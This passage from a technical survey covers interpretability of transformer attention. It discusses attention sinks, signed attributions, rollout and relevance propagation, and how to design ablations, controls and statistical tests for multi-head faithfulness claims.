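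An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention although it has little meaning of its own. In most language models, the main sink is the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) gives two reasons. Softmax forces a head to distribute a total weight of 1 even when no token is relevant, and in a model whose tokens can't attend to later ones, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. It also reports a suggestion that sinks are useful because they slow the mixing of information between tokens.

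Sinks can also occur elsewhere. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found further sinks at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one text in DeepSeek-14B, but few or none in small base models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that sinks move from step to step in language models that generate text by gradually filling in masked tokens.

*BOS Summary* (2026) describes two views of what sinks do. On one view, attending to a sink lets a head do nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues' results for [SEP] support this, since a large weight on a short vector adds little. On the other view, sinks carry information that affects what the model writes.

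Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the attention on average but had a contribution weight of only 0.14. (Their table gives identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one row may be a copying error.) The first token's projected value vector was short and tended to point away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The other tokens' vectors had a similarity of about +0.2 with one another.

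If a sink's value points in the opposite direction to the other tokens' values, a head's output is smallest when most, but not all, of its weight is on the sink. Suppose the other tokens' values average 1 along some direction and the sink's value is −0.25. With a weight of α on the sink, the output is (1 − α) − 0.25α, which is zero when α is 0.8 and −0.25 when α is 1. Cunningham and Muça Cirone observed this pattern in real heads, whose outputs had the smallest norm at sink weights well below 1. As they shrank the first token's value towards zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily.

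The two sides partly use "passive" in different senses. In a GPT-style model, the first token can attend only to itself. If every text begins with the same marker, that marker's vector and its projected values are the same for every text at each layer, so they can't carry any information about the particular text. Only the weight on the marker varies. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* similarly describes the sink's value as a bias term shared by all the tokens that attend to it.

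A model can still depend on a fixed vector. Perplexity may have risen because later layers were trained with that vector present, a common problem when replacing something with zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that suppression is the sink's purpose. Replacing the marker's value with its average over many texts would change nothing, because the value is the same in all of them. A low score for the first token is therefore reasonable when explaining why this text received this prediction, but it doesn't mean that the model doesn't need the token. The argument doesn't extend to [SEP] in BERT or to sinks late in a text, because the vectors for those tokens can carry information from the surrounding words.

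### Does the token support the prediction or oppose it?

Attention weights and norms are never negative, so they can't distinguish a token that supports a prediction from one that opposes it. Contribution weights have a sign, but it is relative to the layer's output, not the prediction. For example, suppose a label's score is the first coordinate of the layer's output minus the second. Token b has a contribution weight of 0.43 through head 2, but it lowers the label's score by 1.2.

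A common way to get the right sign is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the label's score with respect to that weight. For a in head 1, the gradient is 2, so the product is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. For b in head 2, the gradient is −2, so the product is 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2. These products are exactly how much each token changes the score, because the score here is a linear function of the weights. When more layers follow, the gradient describes only how the score responds to a small change in the weight.

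Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked how often explanation methods get the sign wrong. For each input, they took the token with the largest score, ignoring its sign, then removed that token and measured the change in the model's confidence:

ΔC = confidence with the token − confidence without it

The explanation fails if the score and ΔC have opposite signs. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a mask.

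In models with a single attention layer, raw attention failed on 31% of inputs, norm-weighted attention on 24%, attention times gradient on 7%, and random scores on 43%. The transformers in the study, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answer questions about images. Their failure rates were 45% for raw attention, 42% for norm-weighted attention, 29% for attention times gradient, and 47% for random scores. In these transformers, the token with the most attention opposed the prediction nearly as often as a random token did.

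The lack of a sign is only part of why raw attention fails, although Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to it. On one image question-answering dataset, multiplying attention by the gradient lowered the failure rate from 40% to 6%. Using only the gradient's sign lowered it to 27%, and using only its size lowered it to 25%, even though all the scores were then positive. So the gradient also helps by changing which token is selected. The test also counts every wrong sign equally, even if removing the token hardly changes the model's confidence. A method that often selects irrelevant tokens will fail about half the time for that reason alone.

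### Combining heads and layers

All single-layer measures describe what a token's vector supplies at that layer, but in deeper layers that vector already contains information from other tokens. To score an input word, a method has to combine the heads in each layer and trace the result back through the layers below. In the table, A^h is the attention map of head h, Ā is the average map, I is the identity matrix (which connects each token only to itself), and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry.

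| Method | Formula | Assumption about heads |
|---|---|---|
| Head average | Ā = (1/H) Σ_h A^h | All heads matter equally |
| Head maximum | M_ij = max_h A_ij^h | Strong attention from one head is enough, whatever that head adds |
| Attention rollout | T_l = (0.5 Ā_l + 0.5 I) T_(l−1) | Heads matter equally, and together they matter as much as the residual stream |
| Attention flow | Maximum flow from the output to each input token, using the entries of 0.5 Ā + 0.5 I as capacities | Same as rollout |
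| Gradient-weighted maps | Product over layers of I + average over h of (∇A^h ⊙ R^h)⁺ | A head counts only where its attention raises the score |
| Relevance propagation | r_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) r_j | A head's share is proportional to what it adds |

For the running example, the head average is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the maximum is 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. Duplicating a head doesn't change the maximum, which is an advantage over the average. But a single head can determine the maximum even if it adds almost nothing to the output, as may happen with a head that attends to a sink.

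Abnar and Zuidema introduced rollout and flow. Rollout treats a weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another. It multiplies the proportions along each path and adds up the products. Suppose the running example is a model's second layer, updating token c. Averaging the heads and adding the residual stream gives c a share of 0.2 from a, 0.2 from b and 0.6 from itself. If b's vector was 25% a and 75% b after the first layer, while a and c were unmixed, then a's total share in c is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25. Token b's share is 0.15 and c's is 0.6.

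Flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and finds the most that can travel from the output to each input token. Token a can now receive 0.2 directly and another 0.2 through b, because the pipe from b to a has a capacity of 0.25, so its score is 0.4. The scores for b and c are 0.2 and 0.6. The three scores no longer sum to 1, because flow calculates each one separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available.

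Both methods ignore value vectors, feed-forward layers and the sign of each token's contribution, and both give each token the same score whichever label is being explained. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of the propagation that rollout defines, not of how the model's vectors change.

Attention sinks make the problem much worse in language models. If the first token receives about 71% of the attention in every layer, as it does on average in Llama-3.1-8B, rollout moves about 35% of the other tokens' remaining share to it at each layer. After 32 layers, all the other tokens together would have about one millionth of the total. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods favour early tokens in decoders and recommended adjusting for the number of tokens each position can see, but that adjustment wouldn't remove the effect of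 a sink.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) replaces the attention weights in rollout with values specific to a chosen label. For each head, the method takes the gradient of the label's score with respect to the attention map (∇A^h), multiplies it entry by entry by the relevance that propagation assigns to the map (R^h), and sets negative results to zero. A later version from the same group uses the attention map itself in place of R^h. Both versions weight heads by their effect on the label, which is a clear improvement on a plain average.

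Setting negative entries to zero before averaging creates a different problem. With the later version and the label whose score is the first coordinate minus the second, token c raises the score by 0.2 through head 1 and lowers it by 0.2 through head 2, so its net effect is zero. The method discards the negative part and gives c a score of 0.1. Chefer and colleagues criticise rollout because it can give a high score to contributions that should have cancelled, but their own method can do the same when the contributions come from different heads.

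### Relevance propagation and the attention weights

Relevance propagation divides a label's score among the components that produced it, working layer by layer back to the input. In the formula, z_ij is what component i adds to component j, and r is relevance. The total relevance should stay the same at every step. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that multiplying inputs by gradients doesn't preserve this total in attention layers, so some heads are assigned too much relevance and others too little.

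An attention head multiplies weights by values, so an attribution method must divide the credit between them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the main options. One holds the attention weights fixed and passes all the credit to the values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this version CP-LRP. If the score in the running example is the sum of the two coordinates, 2.8, CP-LRP assigns 1.2 to a, 1.2 to b and 0.4 to c, which are the contribution weights multiplied by 2.8. The other version, AttnLRP, gives half the credit to the weight and passes it back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

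CP-LRP can't credit a token for directing a head's attention. An induction head finds the right position using information that a lower head added to the keys, and CP-LRP gives that information no credit. AttnLRP does credit queries and keys, but it splits credit evenly between the two factors of a product, which is arbitrary. You et al. illustrate this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies the first two numbers first, the rule gives them 6 each and gives the third 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the shares are 12, 6 and 6. The explanation therefore depends on the order of multiplication, even though the function is the same.

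They also built two small attention networks without softmax that computed the same function in different orders. The networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Standard attention fixes the order of calculation because softmax comes in the middle, so this experiment doesn't show that AttnLRP gives inconsistent scores for ordinary transformers.

### How the methods compare

The table's first two columns come from Liu and colleagues' tests on image question-answering transformers. The last two come from You and colleagues' tests on BERT-base, which compared each method's scores with the effect of removing one token at a time.

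| Method | Wrong sign (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Correlation with single-token removal, SST | Correlation with single-token removal, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 47% | 0.03 | | |
| Raw attention | 45% | 0.14 | | |
| Rollout | 43% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 46% | 0.15 | | |
| Chefer and colleagues, first version | 27% | 0.19 | | |
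| Chefer and colleagues, later version | 21% | 0.32 | | |
| AttnLRP | | | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | | | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Voita and colleagues scored heads with partial relevance propagation. This method stops at the layer of interest, before reaching the input words, so its poor result at explaining which tokens mattered isn't surprising.

Rollout and flow did well in Abnar and Zuidema's small model, but their success apparently doesn't carry over to larger pretrained models. In the small model's last layer, the correlation with the effect of blanking out each token was 0.71 for rollout, 0.70 for flow and 0.29 for raw attention. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, where Abnar and Zuidema compared the methods with gradients instead, the correlations were only 0.13, 0.14 and 0.09, respectively. You et al. report even lower figures for BERT.

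Results for image transformers are mixed. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), rollout scored 0.211 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 0.367 for last-layer attention. On a second dataset, a method that doesn't use attention beat both. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found that rollout's maps hardly changed when the image changed slightly, but the maps were almost flat, which makes stability easy to achieve. Rollout's faithfulness correlation in that paper was −0.023, which is weak evidence by itself because *HiLRP* (2026) found that the same metric fails to separate good methods from bad ones on modern image transformers.

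The choice of test also affects which method ranks highest. On SST, CP-LRP agreed with single-token removal far better than AttnLRP did. But when You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better than CP-LRP (0.83 to 0.79). On IMDB, both methods did about twice as well in the cumulative test as a ranking based on single-token removal. Long reviews repeat their evidence, so removing one word at a time may miss words that matter jointly, just as removing one head at a time can miss heads that matter jointly.

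Arras and colleagues' history of the field gives another reason for caution, because three methods in turn came out best in comparisons run by their own authors. These were relevance propagation with fixed attention weights in 2022, ALTI-Logit (which divides a score among layers and then tokens) in 2023, and AttnLRP in 2024. Rankings from people who are not proposing a new method are more informative, but there are fewer of them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind makes assumptions, and that researchers should report those assumptions with the heat map.

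Methods that use the values or the gradient usually do better than those that use attention weights alone, and there is little reason to use a plain average over heads to explain a particular label.

### Contribution weights are not unique either

Taking value vectors into account along with attention weights doesn't solve the problem of non-uniqueness. Head 1 produces the same output with weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.6 as with its usual 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The layer's output is therefore still (1.4, 1.4), but the contribution weights change.

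| Token, through head 1 | Usual attention weight | Usual contribution weight | Alternative attention weight | Alternative contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| b | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.21 |

The head's total stays at 0.5, but a's share falls by a third and c's triples. The ranking can change too. If the head's weights were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, a would supply 0.8 of the output and c 0.4. Weights of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 would give the same output, but a would supply 0.4 and c 0.8. The norms and CP-LRP change in the same way because they also multiply the attention weight by the projected value.

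This is a fault only if one wants a score that the output alone determines. Removing a's projected value from head 1 would lower the head's output by 1.2 with the usual weights and by 0.8 with the alternative ones, and the contribution weights correctly reflect that difference.

Like effective attention, contribution weights don't measure the effect that a token has by taking weight from other tokens. For example, b has a contribution weight of 0 in head 1, but if we remove b and rescale the remaining weights, as in Serrano and Smith's erasures, the head's output rises from 1.4 to 1.75.

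## How should each test be changed for a multi-head model?

"The model attended to *dull*" is too vague to test in a transformer, because every head in every layer has its own weight on "dull" for each token it updates. A testable claim specifies the heads and layers, the updated token, and the predicted word or label that the weights supposedly explain. It also specifies whether the supposed cause is an attention map, a head or a token, because each needs a different experiment. The table shows all three experiments on the running example, where the output's two coordinates sum to 2.8.

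| Claim | What to change | Fall in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1's map on this text mattered | Replace head 1's weights with its average weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| Head 1 mattered | Set head 1's output to zero | 1.4 |
| Token a mattered | Set a's projected values to zero in both heads | 1.2 |

Head 1 supplies half of the sum, but the distinctive part of its attention map on this text accounts for only 0.2. Showing that a head mattered therefore doesn't justify presenting its map as the reason for the prediction.

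The choice of updated token can change which heads look important. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, by how much attention each head gave to the part of an image that a question was about. They measured this attention from the last token of the prompt, from the question's tokens or from the answer's tokens. When they switched between these, a median of only 49 of the top 100 heads stayed the same, while rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99.

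The outcome should be a continuous measure, such as the log-probability of the predicted word. In the running example with a threshold of 1, removing head 1 halves the sum without changing the answer. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on a copying task that it got right 99.5% of the time and on additions that it always got wrong. Log-probability could register changes on both tasks, whereas accuracy couldn't fall any further on the additions and could hide a large loss of confidence on the copying task.

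### Scoring heads and tokens together

Jain and Wallace's correlation test compares one set of weights with one ranking of the tokens. Averaging the weights across heads would produce a single set for the test, but it would hide which head each weight came from. In the running example, suppose a label's score is the first coordinate of the output. The averaged weights for a and b are both 0.4, but b contributes nothing to that score.

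A better test gives each head–token pair its own score and measured effect. The table shows both for head 1, with the sum of the coordinates as the outcome. The numbers for head 2 are the same, with a and b exchanged.

| Token, through head 1 | Attention weight | Contribution weight | Change in the sum when its projected value is zero | Change in the sum when its weight is zero and the others are rescaled |
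|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.43 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| b | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.35 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.07 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The two interventions give different results for b and c. The first removes what a token supplies, while the second also redistributes the token's weight to other tokens. Researchers should therefore choose the intervention before they compute a correlation. The contribution weights of Cunningham and Muça Cirone match the first intervention perfectly here, but only because both are computed from the same vectors. The comparison becomes informative when researchers measure the effect on the final prediction, after later layers have processed the change.

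For one updated token in a 128-token text, BERT-base has 18,432 head–token pairs. Grouping them makes the test manageable. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, did this with the pixels of an image. They sorted pixels by importance score into K groups of equal size, replaced one group at a time with the image's average value, and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. Then they compared every pair of groups:

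F = Σ ±(s_i − s_j) / Σ |s_i − s_j|

Here s_i is the total score of the higher-scoring group and s_j is the total score of the other. The sign is plus if the higher-scoring group had at least as large an effect as the other, and minus otherwise. F ranges from −1 to 1 and averages zero for random scores. Pairs of groups with nearly equal scores hardly affect F, which avoids the problem that irrelevant words cause for Kendall's tau.

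On ImageNet, attention from the last layer scored 0.18. Combining layers raised the score to 0.25, using gradients raised it to 0.38, and doing both raised it to 0.46. Scores depend on the number of groups, and last-layer attention fell from 0.32 with 5 groups to 0.14 with 20. The same calculation would work for groups of head–token pairs, though Wu and colleagues didn't try it.

Gradients can also help identify the pairs most worth testing. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) checked gradients against real changes to attention. Their models had to translate words whose correct form depends on an earlier sentence, such as the English "it", which becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German. For each head, they raised the weight from the ambiguous word to the word that determines its meaning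 to 0.99, scaled the head's other weights down in proportion, and measured the change in accuracy. They then tested whether the gradient with respect to that weight, combined over many examples, would have identified which changes improved accuracy.

Ranking by gradient identified the helpful changes moderately well, with an average precision between 0.45 and 0.68 in seven tests. Average precision is 1 if every helpful change ranks above all the rest. These gradients were of a loss that compares the right word with the wrong ones. Gradients of the usual training loss, which scores only the right word, had an average precision below 0.04 in six of the seven tests. By testing only the top-ranked pairs, Maka and colleagues cut the computation by more than 96%.

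The result supports using gradients to choose experiments, but not to replace them. On individual examples, the gradient often changed sign as the weight moved from 0.01 to 0.99, so it is unreliable for a heat map of one prediction. The loss also counted only examples that the model got wrong, so the gradients identified heads that could help more, which may differ from the heads behind the model's correct answers.

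Lowering a weight is closer to a test of faithfulness. Maka and colleagues did this for two heads that attended strongly to the relevant word, and accuracy changed no more than it would by chance. They suspect that other heads served the same function.

A high correlation between scores and effects supports the ranking claim for the chosen intervention and outcome. A low correlation counts against it only if the measured effects are stable. In Huang's experiment, the rankings of GPT-2's heads by effect from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.974, so noise could not have explained a poor match.

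### Shuffling and swapping maps

A token shuffle can apply to one head, to all heads in the same way, or to each head independently. Suppose the weights in the running example move one token to the right, with c's weight going to a. The output becomes (0.6, 1.4) if only head 1 shifts and (0.6, 1.0) if both heads do.

The three versions test different claims. Shuffling one head tests whether the prediction depends on where that head puts its weight while the others work normally. Shuffling all heads in the same way preserves agreement between heads, since two heads that gave the most weight to the same token will still match each other after the shuffle. Shuffling each head independently breaks that agreement as well. The table shows how often, across all possible shuffles, the example's answer stays at yes with a threshold of 2.

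| Shuffle | Share of shuffles that keep the answer at yes |
|---|---|
| Head 1 only | 2/3 |
| Both heads, same shuffle | 1/2 |
| Both heads, independent shuffles | 1/3 |

Independent shuffles do more harm here because they can put both heads' large weights on the same token, where only one head has a useful value. If the two all-head versions give different results in a real model, the prediction depends partly on how the heads' attention maps relate to one another.

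An attention map has one row of weights for each token being updated, so the experimenter must decide beforehand whether to shuffle one row or all of them. In a GPT-style model, each row's weights can be shuffled only among the current token and those before it. A second run should leave the weights on attention sinks in place, since moving them can itself disrupt the model.

Researchers can also replace a chosen set of attention maps with uniform weights. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes doing this for random sets of 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one 8-head layer at a time, without altering the other heads.

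Swapping two heads' attention maps adds a test that is impossible in a single-head model. The swap leaves the head-averaged map unchanged, so if the prediction changes, that average can't fully explain the original prediction. An unchanged prediction shows only that this pairing of maps with heads wasn't necessary, since the two maps may have been nearly identical or other heads may have compensated.

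Copying one head's map to another head is a different test from swapping the two heads' maps. If head 1 receives head 2's map and head 2 keeps its own, the output is (0.6, 1.4), whereas a swap gives (0.6, 0.6). Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, found that the corresponding tests for whole layers can give different results. Copying one layer over another always disturbed predictions at least as much as swapping the two. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layers chosen by the swap test did several times less damage than deleting layers chosen by the copy test, but in Llama-3.1-8B the two tests worked equally well.

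*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) exchanged attention maps between two versions of the same model instead of between heads. Giving one version the other's maps in a middle band of layers transferred much of the other's behaviour, with scores of 0.61 to 0.73. Ten sets of layers elsewhere in the model scored between −0.29 and +0.14. As a check, the experiment also gave the model its own recorded maps, and its logits stayed the same to four decimal places. Every map intervention should include this check.

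### Searching for alternative weights

Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. In a multi-head layer, the search should adjust all the chosen heads together, because a change in one head can offset a change in another. Researchers should also report the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) for each head. If one of 12 heads moved all its weight to different tokens while the others stayed the same, that head's JSD would be 0.69, the maximum, but the average would be only 0.06.

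The JSD doesn't show why an alternative works. Both alternatives in the table keep the sum of the example's coordinates at 2.8.

| Alternative | Head 1 weights | Head 2 weights | Layer output | Average JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space change | 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | (1.4, 1.4) | 0.07 |
| Trade-off between heads | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | (1.0, 1.8) | 0.05 |

A change to the attention weights that lies in the null space leaves the layer's output exactly the same. Such changes exist for any sufficiently long text as a matter of algebra, so finding one reveals little about what the model has learned. Any other change alters the output and works only if later layers use nothing but the sum. A report of the search should therefore split each change into a null-space part and a remainder. This split is straightforward only when the search alters a single layer, because changing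 one layer also changes the projected values in the layers above.

A test should also check whether the model could generate the new attention weights. The rank check by Bhardwaj and colleagues can rule out weights that no queries and keys of the right size would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter went further by training one adversary for the whole dataset, but their adversary also learned new hidden states. A closer test of an existing transformer would retrain only the query and key matrices of the chosen heads, on many texts. Success would show that heads of this kind can consistently produce different attention weights without changing the predictions. Not finding such matrices would be weaker evidence that none exist, since the training might have missed them.

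Even then, a head with new queries and keys is a different head. An attention map that the same head produced on another text is a more natural alternative. Maka and colleagues describe an existing technique that records a head's map on one input and inserts it while the model processes a contrasting input.

Text generation needs a different limit on the output, because a summary or translation takes a long series of predictions. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, proposed one for beam search, which keeps the K most probable partial texts at each step. They would search for different attention weights at every step while keeping the K highest output probabilities within a small margin ε of their original values. They expected the generated text to stay identical, and planned to combine the results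 of all steps into one verdict on the summary.

The limit doesn't quite guarantee identical text. Two words with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.39 could swap ranks with an ε of only 0.01. Small changes also accumulate. The summaries in the dataset average 56 tokens, and if the probability of each token fell from 0.50 to 0.49, the probability of the whole summary would drop to about a third. The experimenter should therefore generate the text again and check whether it has changed. Feeding the model its original summary and comparing the probabilities word by word also helps, because each comparison then uses the same preceding text.

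Baan and colleagues also proposed redirecting a specialised head. Some heads in their summariser attended mostly to locations, and they suggested forcing one to attend to people instead, then checking whether people replaced locations in the summary. They left both experiments for future work. The encoder and decoder each had 32 heads, so they were unsure that changing one would have a visible effect. If it had none, repeating the test on all the heads that attend to locations would show whether the others had compensated for the change.

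### Comparing training runs

Wiegreffe and Pinter compared ordinary models trained from different random seeds to learn how much the attention weights normally vary. In a multi-head model, heads must be matched between runs before they are compared, because head numbers don't correspond from one run to another.

The test should match heads on one set of texts and compare them on another. Choosing the most similar head from many candidates, as Bali and colleagues do, produces some similarity even between unrelated heads. A fair baseline would choose the best match from the same number of unrelated heads, such as those in a distant layer.

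The variation between matched heads across training runs gives a normal range for judging the alternative attention maps that an adversarial search finds. If matched heads differ widely between runs, a claim about one model's attention map may still be true of that model, but it shouldn't be extended to others trained in the same way.

### Erasing groups of heads

Serrano and Smith's erasure test set one attention weight to zero. To test a claim about a token in a transformer, the researcher should zero the attention weights on that token in every relevant head, or remove the token from the input. To test a claim about heads, the researcher should ablate groups of heads as well as single heads, and include heads that are likely to compensate when others are removed.

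Each ablation should run at least twice, once with everything after the removed head recomputed and once with all attention maps fixed as they were in the intact model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares these two versions. In the second, removing the head can change the information that later heads carry, but not their attention weights.

A third run can freeze the outputs of all later components, which leaves only the head's direct effect. Suppose removing a group lowers the correct word's logit by 0.2 when everything recomputes, by 0.35 with the later maps frozen, and by 0.5 with all later outputs frozen. Changes in later attention maps then offset 0.15 of the loss, and other changes another 0.15.

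Later components can also make the damage worse. If the logit fell by 0.8 after they recomputed their outputs, self-repair would be −0.3. Rushing and Nanda think this is better described as breakage, because later components perform worse without the head. Such a head matters more than its direct effect suggests.

Measuring a head's direct effect and its total effect sometimes gives similar results. *Successor Heads* (2023) sorted the behaviour of a head that continues sequences, such as Monday to Tuesday. Under resample ablation, continuing sequences accounted for 33% of that behaviour when measured by direct effect and 30% when measured by total effect.

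A correct ablation zeroes a head's result before the output matrix mixes the heads. Zeroing a slice of the attention layer's output instead removes a little of each head, which can invalidate these tests. Huang found this mistake in existing code. On the copying task, the effects measured with that code had a correlation of only 0.06 with those of a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

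### Choosing controls

Removing any five heads may do some harm, so the effect of removing a chosen group is hard to interpret without a control. The usual control is to remove the same number of random heads from the same layers. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics by 41%, and mean-ablating the same heads lowered it by 36%. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%, with a standard deviation of about 6%.

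Selected heads should be compared with several random sets of heads, because results vary widely from one random set to another. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that one random set in Pythia 1B gave a result of 36%, while eight further sets averaged 8%. Kadir and Sonntag forced heads to attend to the right or wrong part of an image and measured the difference in the probability of the correct answer. Single random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, a range that includes the scores of all 12 selected sets (−0.30 to +0.17). Any selected set could therefore have looked special or useless, depending on which random set it was compared with.

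None of the selected sets beat its random controls on that test. But when Kadir and Sonntag stopped heads from attending to the image at all, blocking two of the selected sets did far more harm than blocking any of 250 random sets. Forcing a head's attention somewhere shows that the head can influence an answer, but blocking its normal attention is better evidence that the model needed it.

Further tests checked for general damage by blocking image attention in whole layers, in sink heads and in random sets of up to 400 heads. These controls scored at most 0.025, compared with about 0.125 for the two selected sets.

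Huang compared five selected heads with 1,000 random draws of five heads from the same layers. Removing the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for the random heads. However, each draw averaged the effects of removing its five heads separately, so this control doesn't show the effect of removing five heads together, which a test for redundancy has to measure.

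Matching by layer becomes difficult for large groups of heads. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed up to 512 heads, including more than half the heads in some late layers. Those layers had too few heads left for a separate control group, so the selected and control groups overlapped.

Controls should also match the size of the disturbance. In the running example, the map swap moves the layer's output by a distance of 1.13, while exchanging the weights of a and b in head 1 moves it by 0.8. If the map swap has a larger effect, that might be only because it moves the output further.

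*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows that a head's apparent importance can depend on which heads it is compared with. Removing one head from Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much harm as removing heads with similar activation norms, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads with similarly large output matrices.

A direct control would add a vector of the same length to the layer's output. A random direction may be too easy a comparison, since many directions have little effect on later layers. A stricter control would use the difference between the layer's outputs on two ordinary texts, scaled to the same length.

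Average attention maps are another useful control. A faithfulness test should use them with the model's original output layer, rather than with a newly trained classifier as Hassid and colleagues did. The maps should be averaged over texts with the same layout as the test text, so that each position plays a similar role.

### Unnatural inputs and internal states

Deleting words or altering heads can put a model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, and its prediction may change for that reason alone.

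Combining realistic parts can still produce an unrealistic state. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a circle that contains all the normal states. If the circle has radius 1 and is centered at the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside. Similarly, two heads' attention maps, taken from different texts, may each be normal but never occur together.

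Measuring an altered state's distance from normal states doesn't reliably reveal when an intervention gets the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways did nothing on any ordinary test prompt, but some interventions produced the expected answer by activating them. On one task, distance from the nearest normal states was worse than chance at identifying these false successes in every model.

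A test on later layers worked better. It repeated the intervention while keeping each later neuron within its normal range for the answer given, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test detected false successes well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. These experiments changed vectors in the residual stream, but the same test could be used after changing attention maps.

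Repeating an experiment with a different replacement attention map is easier. If a shuffled map, an average map and a map from another text all change the prediction in the same direction, the effect is less likely to be an artefact of one replacement method.

### Baselines and statistics in the ICE evaluation

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, applied this kind of comparison to input words. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using attention and gradients to choose the most important 20% of tokens. They then kept only those tokens and measured how much of the prediction survived:

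retention = (score with the chosen tokens − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text)

In one example, a model gives a film review a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are left, and to 0.50 with no text, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 79%. The calculation was repeated with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. If the chosen words beat 46 of the 50, the win rate is 92%. An explanation no better than chance should have a win rate of about 50%.

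Basu and Chakraborty removed the other tokens either by deleting them or by replacing them with text from other examples. The choice sometimes reversed the result. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5, the rates were almost the same, at 77.3% and 77.5%. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher rate. They recommend reporting both rates and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty.

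Attention's win rate also varied with the wording of the prompt. With GPT-2 on short film reviews, it ranged from 43% to 73% across five prompts.

A win rate below 50% has been called "anti-faithful", and 18 of 56 English tests with deletion had one. That label is too strong for most of these cases, because 16 of the 18 win rates were between 40% and 50%.

ICE reports confidence intervals from 200 bootstrap resamples, which repeat the calculation on examples drawn at random from the original set. It also corrects for testing many examples at once. For one example, the p-value is

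p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random sets)

With 50 random sets, p can't be lower than 1/51, or about 0.02. Under ICE's correction, at least 99 of 500 examples would have to reach this minimum p before any counted as significant. For BERT, which had 100 random sets, the requirement is 50 examples, or 10%. No example was significant in 17 of the 20 BERT results, and the smallest nonzero share of significant examples was 11.4%. Some of those 17 results may therefore be zero only because there were too few random sets.

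ICE averages attention over all heads and layers, so its results can't support a claim about any particular head. Its statistics would work for a single head with two changes. The bootstrap should resample whole texts, because the thousands of weights in one text aren't independent observations. Researchers should also choose heads on one set of texts and test them on another, as Huang did.

Repeating the experiment can also change the conclusion. In Huang's first run, the five heads mattered more for copying than for addition (p = 0.078), but the evidence was weaker in a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance (p = 0.274).

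### The full protocol

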